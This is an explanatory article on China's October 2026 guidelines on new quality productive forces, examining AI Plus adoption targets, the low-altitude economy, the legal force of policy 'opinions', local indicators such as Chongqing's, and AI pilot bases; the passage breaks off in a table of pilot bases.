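# AI Plus and the low-altitude economy in China's October 2026 guidelines

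## The October 2026 guidelines and what force they have

On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*, a policy document that state media call "guidelines" in English. It covers subjects as varied as basic research, grain, nuclear fission and vocational schools, as well as AI Plus and the low-altitude economy. AI Plus is the national programme for using AI across industry, consumption, public services and government. The low-altitude economy is business built on civilian flight at low height, including drones, air taxis, small aircraft and the services that support them. The full Chinese text is in *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), from Xinhua, the state news agency.

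The Central Committee leads the Party, which appoints and can remove officials, and the State Council runs the ministries, so a document from both reaches every province and department. This one also has Xi Jinping's authority behind it. Its opening sentence repeats the title of *发展新质生产力是推动高质量发展的内在要求和重要着力点*, a speech that Xi, the Party's general secretary, gave to a Politburo study session in January 2024. In the speech, he complained of officials who announced "high-quality development" and then went back to crude expansion at the first difficulty. The closing part of the guidelines deals with the same concern.

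### New quality productive forces

Xi brought the phrase "new quality productive forces" into use in 2023. Wenhui Bao (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, traced its rise from a remark on a provincial tour to the Party's annual economic conference, a Politburo session and then the national legislative meetings, where Xi stressed that each place should develop these forces according to its own conditions. "Productive forces" is a Marxist term for workers, their tools and the materials they work on. The official definition of the new kind, given in China Daily's *The ABCs of new quality productive forces* (2024), is advanced productivity that is led by innovation and "freed from traditional economic growth models". In other words, growth should come more from better technology and organisation, and less from additional workers, construction and borrowing.

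In China Daily's *Top-level policies to boost new quality productive forces* (2026), Fu Yifu calls the guidelines the first systematic policy document on these forces. Fu's domestic reason for the policy is that property and infrastructure investment, which drove growth for years, now yields diminishing returns, and the industries that should replace it are still maturing. Vice-Premier He Lifeng gave a foreign reason in a November 2025 article, translated by Sinocism, which described great-power rivalry as a contest over productive forces.

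For a yardstick the drafters chose a large rise in total factor productivity, or TFP. This is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. A factory that makes 10 percent more goods with the same staff and the same machines has raised its TFP by 10 percent. For a whole economy, statisticians usually calculate it as a remainder:

growth in TFP = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

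Suppose output grows by 5 percent in a year and capital by 6 percent, while the workforce stays the same size and capital earns half of all income. Capital then accounts for 3 percentage points of the growth and TFP for the other 2.

Wasteful investment should, in principle, lower TFP. A city that borrows to build another robot factory raises its output, but if the factory then stands half idle, the extra capital drags TFP down. But the drafters set no figure for TFP. Because it is calculated as a remainder, it also absorbs every error in the other numbers, and nobody can measure it for a single project in time to stop that project. Tao and Ma (2026), in *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*, an article in the state-run Global Times, call TFP the "core indicator" but illustrate China's progress with figures that investment alone can push up. They report that value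 added in high-tech manufacturing rose 16.7 percent in the year to August 2026, against 5.2 percent for industry as a whole, and that production of industrial robots rose 34.6 percent.

### Nineteen measures in five areas

Between a statement of principles and a closing part on implementation stand 19 numbered measures.

| Area | Measures | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technological innovation | 1–5 | Basic research, core technologies, national laboratories, companies' research, bringing results to market |
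| Joining science to industry | 6–10 | Traditional, emerging and future industries, the digital economy, AI Plus |
| Development approaches | 11–13 | Low-carbon production, green policy tools, energy |
| Institutions and mechanisms | 14–17 | Research management, market regulation, finance, opening to the world |
| Talent | 18–19 | Training, pay, movement between employers |

Measure 10 is devoted to AI Plus. Its four sentences cover spreading AI through industry, and the last calls for keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The low-altitude economy shares a single sentence with commercial spaceflight at the end of measure 7, on emerging industries, which makes their growth conditional on safety. Measure 15, on market regulation, includes a clause of 13 Chinese characters calling for stronger governance of AI, biology and other fields, among provisions on antitrust and intellectual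 property. Stronger governance need not mean more on-site inspections, because the same measure calls for fewer of them and more supervision by data.

The guidelines set no budgets, deadlines or numerical targets, apart from the figure in the name of an existing farm programme, which refers to 100 billion *jin* (50 million tonnes) of extra grain capacity. They do not assign any measure to a ministry, and they set no penalties for makers of AI systems or drones. They also do not mention companion chatbots, although binding rules on those had been in force since 15 July 2026.

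Some of the missing detail is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), 28 of the plan's 109 major projects serve new quality productive forces.

### Where an "opinion" ranks

The Chinese title uses the word *yijian*, "opinions", which is the term for an official document that sets out views on an important question and ways of handling it. Opinions are a separate category from laws, and the two bind different parties.

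| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone | The Civil Aviation Law |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Everyone within its scope | The 2023 interim regulations on drone flight, issued jointly with the Central Military Commission |
| Departmental rules, often titled "measures" or "interim measures" | Ministries and regulators | Companies and people in the field concerned | The 2026 rules on companion chatbots |
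| Opinions | The Central Committee, the State Council or both; ministries also issue them | Officials and departments | The October 2026 guidelines |
| Ministry plan | One ministry or several | The ministries' own offices and their local counterparts | The 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing |

The first three rows are legislation, in descending order of authority. Under China's Legislation Law, a department may add to the duties of citizens or companies only if a law or a State Council act gives it grounds to. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, departmental rules can create only light penalties, such as warnings and limited fines, and documents below that level can create none. A regulator therefore cannot fine a company for ignoring the October guidelines unless a law, a regulation or a set of measures provides for the fine.

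Politically, however, an opinion from the Central Committee and the State Council outranks anything a single ministry can write, and officials who ignore it risk their careers. In Xinhua's *国家发展改革委有关负责人就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026), an interview about the guidelines, an official of the state planning agency called carrying them out a "major political task" for regions and departments. The legislature has had a smaller part in this policy. NPC Observer's *State Council's June 2025 Report* records that a deputy head of the planning agency presented a progress report on new quality productive forces, rather than a bill, to the legislature's Standing Committee in June 2025.

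Opinions affect companies indirectly, usually through funding and approvals. Ministries and provinces write their own plans to carry out the central text, then favour firms that fit those plans. RAND, a US research organisation, sorts the tools of Chinese industrial policy under Xi into five channels (fiscal, financial, real economy, Party-firm and overseas) and 18 instruments. The October guidelines include several of these. Small technology companies are to deduct more of their research spending from tax. Banks are to design loans for innovative businesses, and government investment funds are to draw private money into young companies. A company's own research project can become a national one if it meets a strategic need. A company can legally decline all of this, but its competitors may take the money.

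This has already happened once with AI Plus. The State Council issued opinions on the programme in August 2025, and five months later eight ministries followed with a plan for AI in manufacturing. In *Beijing is talking about the real economy again*, chinapolicy notes that the plan had numerical targets for 2027, including 500 application scenarios. If the authorities want to forbid something or fine someone, they have to write rules instead.

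### The regulators, and one word for safety and security

Four agencies do most of this work for AI and low-altitude flight.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, including online content, algorithms and chatbots open to the public. It doubles as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning agency. It drafts the five-year plans, approves large investments and coordinates programmes that cut across ministries.
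- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry, and it writes many of the sector plans.
- The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certifies aircraft, licenses operators and pilots, and sets the rules of civilian flight.

Of the four, only the NDRC appears by name in the guidelines.

The guidelines use the word *anquan* (安全) five times. It means both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, so it covers a drone that falls on a street as well as a drone over a military base. Xinhua's English summary translates it as "security" where the leadership wants to balance it with development, "safe" for AI, and "secure" for a national data market. English-language reports use "safety" in the low-altitude sentence. The fifth use concerns data crossing the border. An English reader therefore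 sees separate ideas and may take "safe" AI to mean only AI that does not malfunction, although the Chinese word also covers protection against deliberate harm.

An unnamed NDRC official interpreted *anquan* (safety or security) broadly in an interview that appears more fully in Beijing News' *国家发展改革委有关负责同志就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026). Asked how to balance development and *anquan*, the official listed technology ethics, data security and industrial risks as dangers to study in advance, and called for better laws, ethics reviews and supervision. The official did not mention accidents separately.

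### Warnings to officials

In the same interview, the NDRC official described what had gone wrong since 2023. Some places took new quality productive forces to mean only emerging and future industries, and neglected upgrading older ones. Some pursued growth without reform, and others picked the same industries as their neighbours. The official called the guidelines' four principles a "correction" of such habits: let innovation lead, put reform first, suit local conditions, and build the new before breaking the old. The official explained that old industries should go only once new ones are firmly established, because otherwise jobs will disappear in between.

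The closing part turns this into prohibitions. Regions and departments must not drift from the "real economy" into the "virtual" one, chase size for its own sake, inflate bubbles, let industry hollow out or let gaps open between old and new sectors. Officials may not misuse policy in the name of new quality productive forces, and those who cause major losses by rushing in en masse or investing blindly will be held seriously accountable. The NDRC official said governments must stop, for example, luring investors with ruinous offers, copying fashionable projects and burning money.

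Because the guidelines promote AI so strongly, readers could easily mistake "virtual" for "digital". chinapolicy cites Mei Hong, president of the China Computer Federation, who warns against equating the digital economy with the virtual one. Software, telecommunications and electronics manufacturing count as part of the real economy, as does digital technology that serves production. On this official view, AI is productive when it improves inspection or scheduling in a factory, but a rise in an AI company's valuation does not count as productive.

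It is hard to judge how much effect the threat of accountability will have, because the guidelines define neither "major losses" nor "blind" investment and name no body to investigate. Party discipline can fill part of the gap. Since their revision in December 2023, the Party's disciplinary regulations have allowed penalties, up to expulsion, for leading officials whose distorted idea of achievement causes considerable losses. But such punishment comes after the money has been spent, and perhaps after the official has moved to another post. Measures 7 and 8 also list the favoured industries by name, from robots and new-energy vehicles to quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces, and a local leader who wants to please Beijing could follow that list instead of the warnings. To address this, the guidelines call for regions to choose industries that suit their own resources and to cooperate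 along supply chains, with the richer east helping the rest of the country. They do not specify who decides that a given city should not make robots.

The NDRC and the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Office, a Party body that serves the leadership's commission on economic policy, are to coordinate between regions and departments, plan strategy, and monitor and evaluate the results. Major matters go to the Central Committee and the State Council. The guidelines set no targets, so the two offices will have to decide what to measure, and the text contains no commitment to publish their findings.

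### How others read the document

Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) opens with tighter oversight of the drive into advanced technology, then covers the ban on misusing policy and the accountability of officials. Xinhua's English summary covers the encouragement for small technology companies to spend more on research, the talent policies and a foreign ambassador's praise. It omits the bans on bubbles, the threat to officials and the low-altitude sentence. Tao and Ma report the prohibitions near the end of an article that is otherwise mostly about support for business. Reuters' emphasis on the warnings is closer to the NDRC's own account, which lists correcting mistakes as one of three reasons for issuing the document now. The other two are to put Xi's thinking into practice and to guide the first year of the new five-year plan. However, most of the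 19 measures promise support of some kind, which the Reuters headline does not mention.

The economists quoted in state media mostly explain the policy and seldom scrutinize it. Tian Yun, a Beijing-based economist, told the Global Times that stronger support for companies' role in innovation was an important institutional change. Xi Junyang, a professor at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told the same paper that the policy did not mean abandoning traditional industries, since intelligent technology could revitalize them. Wallstreetcn's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动* republished a state television report from the same day that attributed nearly the same sentence to Liu Zhenzhong, a researcher at an NDRC institute. The match may come from a shared briefing or careless editing, but in either case the two quotations are not independent opinions.

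China Daily's *Guidelines address gap between ‘old’ and ‘new’ sectors* (2026) prints more critical remarks from interviews with Zhong Huiyong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Teng Tai of the WANB New Economy Institute, without identifying which of them made each remark. The excerpts describe capital and policy support crowding into a few emerging sectors and inflating asset prices there, while pressure on older industries grows. They support using TFP as a yardstick because it favours efficiency, whether a sector is labelled "old" or "new". They also go further than the guidelines, arguing that government should fund basic research, protect intellectual property and police competition, but should not select projects on the market's behalf. This advice fits poorly with the guidelines, which name favoured industries and promote chosen company projects to national status.

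The people interviewed are less worried about AI itself. They say fears of too much computing capacity "need not be overstated" because every industry can use it and it can serve customers anywhere in the country, so a local surplus is little evidence of a national one. The argument is sound about location, but it does not show that total demand will catch up before the chips are out of date, which also matters to investors who borrowed to buy them.

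Al Bayan's *الصين تحذّر من فقاعة ذكاء اصطناعي* (2026) reported that Wu Qing, the chairman of China's securities regulator, warned of an AI bubble in June 2026. Within three weeks of the guidelines' publication, a downturn raised doubts about the valuations and profits of Chinese AI companies. Analysts in CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?* (2026) thought the downturn would not necessarily harm the country's wider AI ambitions. The guidelines' ban on bubbles is addressed to officials, who largely cannot control share prices. They do control spending on industrial parks, subsidies and state funds, where losses can take years to show.

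## The 2025 AI Plus plan and its adoption targets

The October guidelines require officials to implement AI Plus in full but give no figures for it. The figures are in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has published in English. The document names six fields where AI should spread and eight kinds of support, and sets targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The best-known target is for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent by 2027. It is hard to check because the State Council did not say what the 70 percent is a share of.

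### From slogan to plan

The government first announced AI Plus in the premier's annual work report to the legislature in March 2024. At first it was only "a broad slogan", according to *China is banking on AI as next driver of growth*, an opinion article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The premier repeated it in 2025. The name follows Internet Plus, a mid-2010s campaign to bring older industries online. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, dates the launch to the leadership's economic conference in December 2024, but agrees that AI Plus was mostly a signal to mobilise resources until August 2025.

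The main reason for the programme is demographic, according to *The AI Plus initiative*, a briefing by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021, and forecasters expect it to shrink by 100 to 200 million by 2050. The share of people over 60 is now about 22 percent and is expected to reach 32.5 percent by 2035. The leadership still wants growth to average at least 4.5 percent a year until 2035. With fewer workers, much of that growth has to come from higher total factor productivity (TFP). The NDRC, China's planning agency, also linked the plan to productivity, writing in its explainer that AI Plus "can reshape the path to improving total factor productivity".

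### The six fields

The State Council dated its opinions 21 August 2025 and published them on 26 August. They are addressed to provincial governments and ministries, with the NDRC as coordinator. Each field has two to four groups of tasks, and the table lists one task from each field.

| Field | A task from the plan |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Build open, shared, high-quality scientific datasets |
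| Industry | Develop smart farm machinery, agricultural drones and farm robots |
| Consumption | Develop connected cars, AI phones and computers, smart-home devices and wearables |
| Public welfare | Use AI to help doctors diagnose patients |
| Governance | Use AI in public tendering and in supervising the deals |
| Global cooperation | Help developing countries build up their own AI capabilities |

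The State Council is more cautious about AI in some fields than in others. It wants AI to advance "in an orderly fashion" in diagnosis and health insurance, and in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way in government offices. The paragraphs on factories, farms and services have no such qualifiers and instead use "accelerate" and "vigorously develop". The State Council also wants officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer innovation towards areas that create work.

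Two of the plan's tasks concern businesses that regulators later treated more cautiously. Under consumption, the State Council wanted faster development of companionship apps, and under public welfare it praised AI's role in "providing emotional comfort". Binding rules on companion chatbots took effect less than a year later. The State Council also wanted companies to combine AI with low-altitude flight, which it listed alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces as a source of new consumer products.

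### The eight supports

Points 7 to 14 of the plan deal with what companies and agencies need before they can use AI widely. The first three cover models, data and computing power. The State Council wants cheaper methods of training and running models, and better tests of what they can do. It also wants clearer property and copyright rules for data, and ways to pay those who supply it. Trivium China explains that governments and companies currently gain little by sharing their data, so valuable datasets stay with the organisations that made them. For computing power, the plan supports domestic AI chips and the software that runs on them, very large computing clusters, and a national network that links data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, to customers in the east.

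Point 10 covers turning a working model into a product. It provides for national pilot bases, where developers test applications under real conditions, and for rules that tolerate honest failure in trials. Point 11 supports open-source software and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to it. Point 12 covers training and keeping skilled people, and its suggestions include stock options.

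In point 13, the State Council calls for more government purchasing and more "patient capital", meaning investors who can wait years for a return. It also wants better evaluation of state investment in AI. Trivium China reads this as a sign that Beijing already saw wasteful investment as a risk to the programme, 14 months before it warned officials against bubbles in the October guidelines. Point 13 also covers laws and ethics codes, and point 14 covers safety.

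### What the targets count

By 2027, China aims to integrate AI broadly and deeply with the six fields and raise adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" above 70 percent. By 2030, it aims to raise adoption above 90 percent and make the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth. By 2035, it aims to have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and society. Of these goals, only adoption has numerical targets.

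The plan gives only some idea of what its 70 percent adoption target measures. A terminal is a device that a person or machine uses to reach a service, and the consumption section gives examples, from phones to robots. An agent is software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. *China's digital push accelerates* (Li, 2026) describes agents as going beyond systems that can "chat and analyze". The State Council does not say whether owning a terminal counts as adoption or, if somebody has to use it, how often. It also does not say whether the 70 percent is a share of people, households, firms, devices or industries.

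The Chinese text carried by Xinhua uses the same term for the 2027 and 2030 targets, *yingyong pujilü* (应用普及率), roughly how widely applications have spread. CSET's English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which look like two measures. The Chinese also has the word *deng* (等), "and others", after "agents", so the list of things to count is open-ended.

*Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, correctly notes that there is no guidance on how penetration will be measured. Other sources have interpreted the targets in different ways. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* took the target to be 70 percent of the population, or nearly one billion people. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* also took it to refer to people, and compared the goal with the spread of mobile payments. Singer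 wrote of applications across 90 percent of "wide swaths" of the economy. 中国电子报 (2025), a Chinese electronics industry newspaper, gave connected cars, AI phones and smart-home devices as examples of terminals, and called a rate above 70 percent by 2027 an optimistic estimate.

A hypothetical town with 100 firms shows how much depends on the choice. Ten firms are large, with 500 workers each, and 90 are small, with 10 each, for a total of 5,900 workers. Eight of the large firms and 18 of the small ones have an AI tool. In each firm that has the tool, 100 people use it every week if the firm is large, and 5 do if it is small. Three-quarters of all the workers own a phone that can run an AI assistant.

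| Definition of adoption (invented figures) | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms that have an AI tool | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Workers who own a phone that can run AI | 4,425 of 5,900 | 75% |
| Workers employed by a firm that has a tool | 4,180 of 5,900 | 71% |
| All firms that have a tool | 26 of 100 | 26% |
| Workers who use a tool at work every week | 890 of 5,900 | 15% |

The town has already passed the 2027 target under the first three definitions but is far short of it under the last two. A mayor free to choose the definition could therefore announce success without installing anything.

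### Official figures so far

As of early December 2026, no ministry appears to have published a national figure for the plan's own indicator, though officials have published several similar figures. An MIIT official said on 20 July 2026 that AI penetration exceeded 30 percent among major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). If this were the measure, the rate would have to more than double by the end of 2027 to meet the target, and it would still exclude small firms, which probably use AI less.

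Counting people gives a different result. The National Data Administration estimated in *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) that China had about 250 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024, or about 18 percent of the population. This estimate predates most of the growth in agents. The rate would be fairly easy to update, since the official survey of internet use, CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), now covers generative AI too.

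Looser definitions produce much higher numbers. Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) reports that 89.6 percent of major industrial firms had carried out some digital upgrading by December 2025. A new stock-control system could count as a digital upgrade without containing any AI, so this figure does not measure progress towards the 90 percent target. Xinhua's *Official* (2026) gives the industry minister's figures of a core AI industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and over 6,200 AI companies. These figures cover the firms that sell AI and exclude those that buy it.

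Local governments have to report on the target even though they lack a definition of it. Chongqing, a very large municipality in the south-west, issued an AI plan on 31 July 2026, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The city government copied the 90 percent target for 2030 but put a dash where the 2025 figure should be. It marked the target as "expected", the Chinese planning term for a goal that officials hope to reach, rather than a binding one. It also promised to set up a system to monitor key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements, which suggests that the system did not yet exist.

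Even simpler quantities have proved hard to count. The city's planning commission (重庆市发展和改革委员会) earlier circulated a draft for comment, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, and several of its figures for 2025 differ widely from those in the final plan.

| Chongqing indicator | 2025 figure, draft | 2025 figure, final | 2030 target, draft | 2030 target, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 89 | 392 | 200 | 1,000 |
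| High-quality datasets | 340 | 85 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AI Plus scenarios | 100 | 30 | 300 | 200 |

By the final plan's count, Chongqing already had almost twice as many AI companies in 2025 as the draft's target for 2030. This is most likely because officials changed the definitions between the two versions, although the final plan does not explain the changes. If one city's count of companies can change by a factor of four within one planning exercise, a national adoption rate compiled from provincial returns would mean little without a common definition.

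### What the plan asks for on safety

Point 14 lists three technical risks: models whose workings nobody can inspect, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. The State Council wants developers to protect models, data, infrastructure and applications, and the authorities to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It favours "categorized and graded management", in which riskier uses face stricter control. Point 13 says that departments should improve AI laws and "optimize" the existing security assessments and filings.

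The 2025 plan already contains the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", which the October 2026 guidelines apply to AI Plus within China. In the plan, the phrase appears in the section on global cooperation, where the State Council discusses assessing AI's risks with other countries. The plan sets measurable targets only for the spread of AI, the 70 and 90 percent adoption rates, and none for safety.

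Chongqing's final plan went further. Only two of its 13 indicators are binding, and both concern safety. Illegal information may make up no more than 5 percent of training data, and at least 90 percent of what models generate must pass content checks. The plan gives no 2025 figures for these two goals either, and a note under the table describes all 13 indicators as guidance and policy reference, so it is unclear what "binding" would mean for a company. Content checks are also a narrow test of safety, since a model that gives a chemical plant the wrong valve setting might pass them.

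### AI Plus in the five-year plan

The legislature passed the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted the outline's promise of "extraordinary measures" in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. The outline also calls for the full implementation of AI Plus, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). The October guidelines therefore repeated an instruction the legislature had already approved.

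The outline covers digital policy in one part with three chapters, according to the contents list in the text from Xinhua. The first chapter is on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, the second is on applying digital and intelligent technology everywhere, and the third is on a "healthy and orderly" environment for development. This order is close to that of the 2025 plan, except that the outline puts the supports before the uses.

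Trivium China noted that the 2025 plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and concluded that Beijing cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about winning a race to build the most powerful system. But the draft outline of March 2026 included exploring paths to AGI, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China had considered this possible because Chinese policymakers tend to follow global technology trends. The government work report of the same day still emphasized adoption, including faster use of terminals and agents and large-scale commercial application in key sectors.

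### Whether more adoption means more productivity

Supporters of the targets can point to Internet Plus. In Singer's account, the central government clearly signalled demand, local governments and private investors filled in the gaps, and many projects failed while some succeeded. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. A vague number can be enough to send such a signal. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati's analysis for the German research institute MERICS, treats the 70 and 90 percent targets as aspirations that tell officials and firms where to direct their efforts. The United States Studies Centre thinks the tight timetable gives the programme impetus, and notes that an earlier industrial plan greatly expanded Chinese manufacturing despite mixed results in aircraft and chips.

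These precedents support the claim that targets move money and effort, but they are weaker evidence that targets raise productivity. Singer mentions that the economy grew by more than 6 percent a year after 2015, but growth was slowing in those years, so the figure cannot show that Internet Plus raised growth.

Individual workplaces provide more direct evidence. People's Daily Online describes an asphalt factory in Shandong where operators used to adjust the settings by hand whenever the raw material changed. An AI model that learns from sequences of sensor readings now makes these adjustments and can respond to some faults by itself. Manual operations in the control room fell by more than 80 percent and on-site workload by more than a third. Xinhua reporters 叶 and 郭 (2026) found similar gains on farms. One system recognises the faces of over 7,000 cattle and tracks their feeding and health.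 It raised feed efficiency by 25 percent and cut disease by 20 percent. At a blueberry farm in Hebei, four or five people now look after 78 greenhouses that once needed 20 to 30.

At the blueberry farm, each worker used to manage two or three greenhouses and now manages at least 15, a very large gain in output per worker if the harvest stayed the same. The effect on TFP is smaller, because the farm also had to buy sensors, spraying robots and automatic vents, which count as capital. Some of the gain may have little to do with AI, since a vent that opens at a set temperature needs only a thermostat. The asphalt factory's figures show a reduction in work, but the article gives no numbers for output or cost. State media also chose these cases because they went well.

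Broader surveys would help, and statisticians have begun to run them. The National Bureau of Statistics' team in Hefei surveyed 200 manufacturers of all sizes, and 魏 (2026) reported marked improvements from AI. But Hefei has subsidised the AI industry for years and hosts a national AI cluster, so its factories probably found it easier to start using AI than most.

Singer's objection to the targets was financial. Mobile payments and food delivery worked from the start, so investors in the 2010s only had to pay for growth. AI needs months or years of development in each setting. A hospital, for instance, has to fit it to medical routines, regulations and existing software. Investors were leaving just when this work needed long-term funding. Venture investment in Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and the second-quarter total of 4.7 billion dollars was the lowest in a decade.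 Singer expected most AI Plus projects to stall as a result.

The argument about money is now weaker. By June 2026 China's securities regulator was worried about an AI bubble, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting shortage of investors. However, a boom in shares does not necessarily reach the small companies that adapt software for hospitals. The argument about the work still holds. Free Chinese models, which MIIT says users worldwide have downloaded more than 10 billion times, lower the cost of starting, but somebody still has to connect them to patient records and take responsibility for errors.

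Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University quoted by Trivium China, argues more generally that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it, because a general-purpose technology has to reach small and medium-sized firms in many sectors, and market demand does that faster than central planning. China also lacks strong institutions for training ordinary engineers. Trivium China partly agrees, and adds that the state wants its own industrial giants to lead, although many are not ready. In a 2022 survey, only 4.5 percent of executives at state-owned enterprises said their digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60 percent said it was at an early stage. The later finding that 89.6 percent of major industrial firms have upgraded does not refute this, because a firm can upgrade and still be disappointed.

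Trivium China expects consumers to take up AI quickly, since most already use digital platforms and payments. If phones and smart-home devices count towards the 70 percent target, the government could reach it largely through people replacing old phones, while factories change little.

Arcesati suggests output per worker in each industry as a better measure of success than the number of robots installed. It would not separate the effect of AI from that of other investment, but companies could not raise it by buying tools and leaving them unused. None of Chongqing's 13 indicators measures output per worker. Besides the adoption rate and the two safety goals, they cover such things as computing power, datasets, AI companies and international conferences.

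## How the October 2026 guidelines extend AI Plus across industries

In measure 10 of the October guidelines, the Party's Central Committee joined the State Council in ordering AI Plus. The measure adds little to the 2025 plan and is narrower in places. In Xinhua's full text, the three sentences before the one on risk cover older industries and a few named products, the supply of technology, and the places where companies test and use AI. The measure sets no tasks for hospitals and schools, although the 2025 plan did. It also leaves out AI agents, which officials have made central to the plans for factories and software.

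### Old industries and named products

The October 2026 guidelines call for AI to transform traditional industries. Measure 6 lists eight of these: mining, metallurgy, chemicals, light industry, textiles, machinery, shipbuilding and construction. Manufacturers are to get funding and tax relief for technical upgrades.

The plan for AI in manufacturing that eight agencies published in January 2026 gives far more detail on how factories should use AI. An appendix in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) describes uses by industry. In steel mills, AI models should monitor equipment, adjust process settings, forecast steel quality and trace defects to their cause. In cement works, they should help control the kiln and predict the strength of clinker, the material it produces. The standard strength test for cement takes 28 days, so a reliable forecast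 would let operators correct the mix while the kiln is still running. Textile mills should use AI to track yarn tension and repair blemishes automatically.

Measure 10 also calls for faster use of connected new-energy vehicles, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots. The equivalent list in the 2025 plan mentioned robots in general, and also included smart-home devices and wearables. Both lists end with "and others", so the new one doesn't exclude smart-home devices or wearables, but its specific mention of humanoid robots shows that they have risen in official favour.

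These products need very different amounts of policy support. Consumers will buy AI phones when they replace their old ones, with or without a policy. The manufacturing plan provides for tests and safety assessments of self-driving cars, and for pilot programmes that allow approved models onto the market and the road. The eight agencies want training grounds and model production lines for humanoid robots, and want factories to be among the first users. A fixed arm is often cheaper for a task that never changes, so humanoids make the most sense in workplaces that people already use and that would cost too much to rebuild.

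### Computing power, algorithms and data

Measure 10 also calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, and for an efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. The 2025 plan had a section on each of these three inputs. Measure 9 calls for building the national computing network, which the 2025 plan also covered.

Supply has grown quickly. Yicai's *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署* (2026) cites MIIT's figure of 2,592 exaflops for China's AI computing capacity, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. National Business Daily's *软件产业迎利好！工信部* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese models were handling more than 500 trillion tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) a day. That is about 350,000 tokens a day for every person in the country.

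Use of AI has grown more slowly than the technology that supports it. China Business Herald's *突出赋能应用 “人工智能+”向纵深推进* (2026) cites estimates by a research institute under MIIT that the AI industry grew by 40 percent in 2025. The foundation layer, which includes computing, grew by 59 percent and the model layer by 189 percent. Applications made up 55 percent of the total. If these three layers are the whole industry, applications must have grown by less than 30 percent. This gives officials a good reason to concentrate on use.

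Data is harder to supply than computing power, because much of it is held inside factories in forms that no model can read. Under the manufacturing plan's "model-data resonance" scheme, officials list the data that industrial models need, companies build datasets to match, and developers use the datasets to improve the models. In *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) offers up to 20 million yuan (about 3 million dollars) for a platform that helps companies turn industrial data, including the know-how of veteran workers, into usable datasets. It offers the same maximum for research on industrial models and agents, and up to 10 million yuan for tools that make them secure.

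### How a pilot base works

Under the third sentence, officials are to set up national pilot bases and "high-value" applications in ways that suit each industry and locality. The 2025 plan already provided for pilot bases and for treating industries differently. Suiting the locality is a theme throughout the guidelines, and here it means that cities should not build a base only because their neighbours have one.

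The bases are supposed to solve problems like that of a robot start-up in Zhejiang province. 浙江日报's *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (2026) reports that the start-up's prototype picked up objects every time in the laboratory but often missed on a production line. A new angle or dimmer light can be enough to make a robot miss. Other companies had trained a model but could not find a real workplace to test it in, or wanted to buy AI but had no standard for judging it.

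A pilot base gives such a company the computing power, data and existing models it lacks, then arranges tests in a working plant, a hospital or a training hall. Developers fix the failures and test again. Once a product works reliably, the base can turn the method into a standard and offer the product to others.

More than 30 national bases existed by the start of December 2026, according to Xinhua. Zhejiang has six of them. The table lists those six and three others.

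| Field | Place | What it does, or its status |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Hangzhou | Tests medical AI and offers models, data and computing online |
| Earth science | Hangzhou | Prepares geological and satellite data for training models |
| Embodied AI (AI that controls a robot's body) | Hangzhou | Trains robots for work such as inspection, cooking and fruit picking |
| Culture and tourism | Hangzhou | Offers ready-made modules for guides and customer service |
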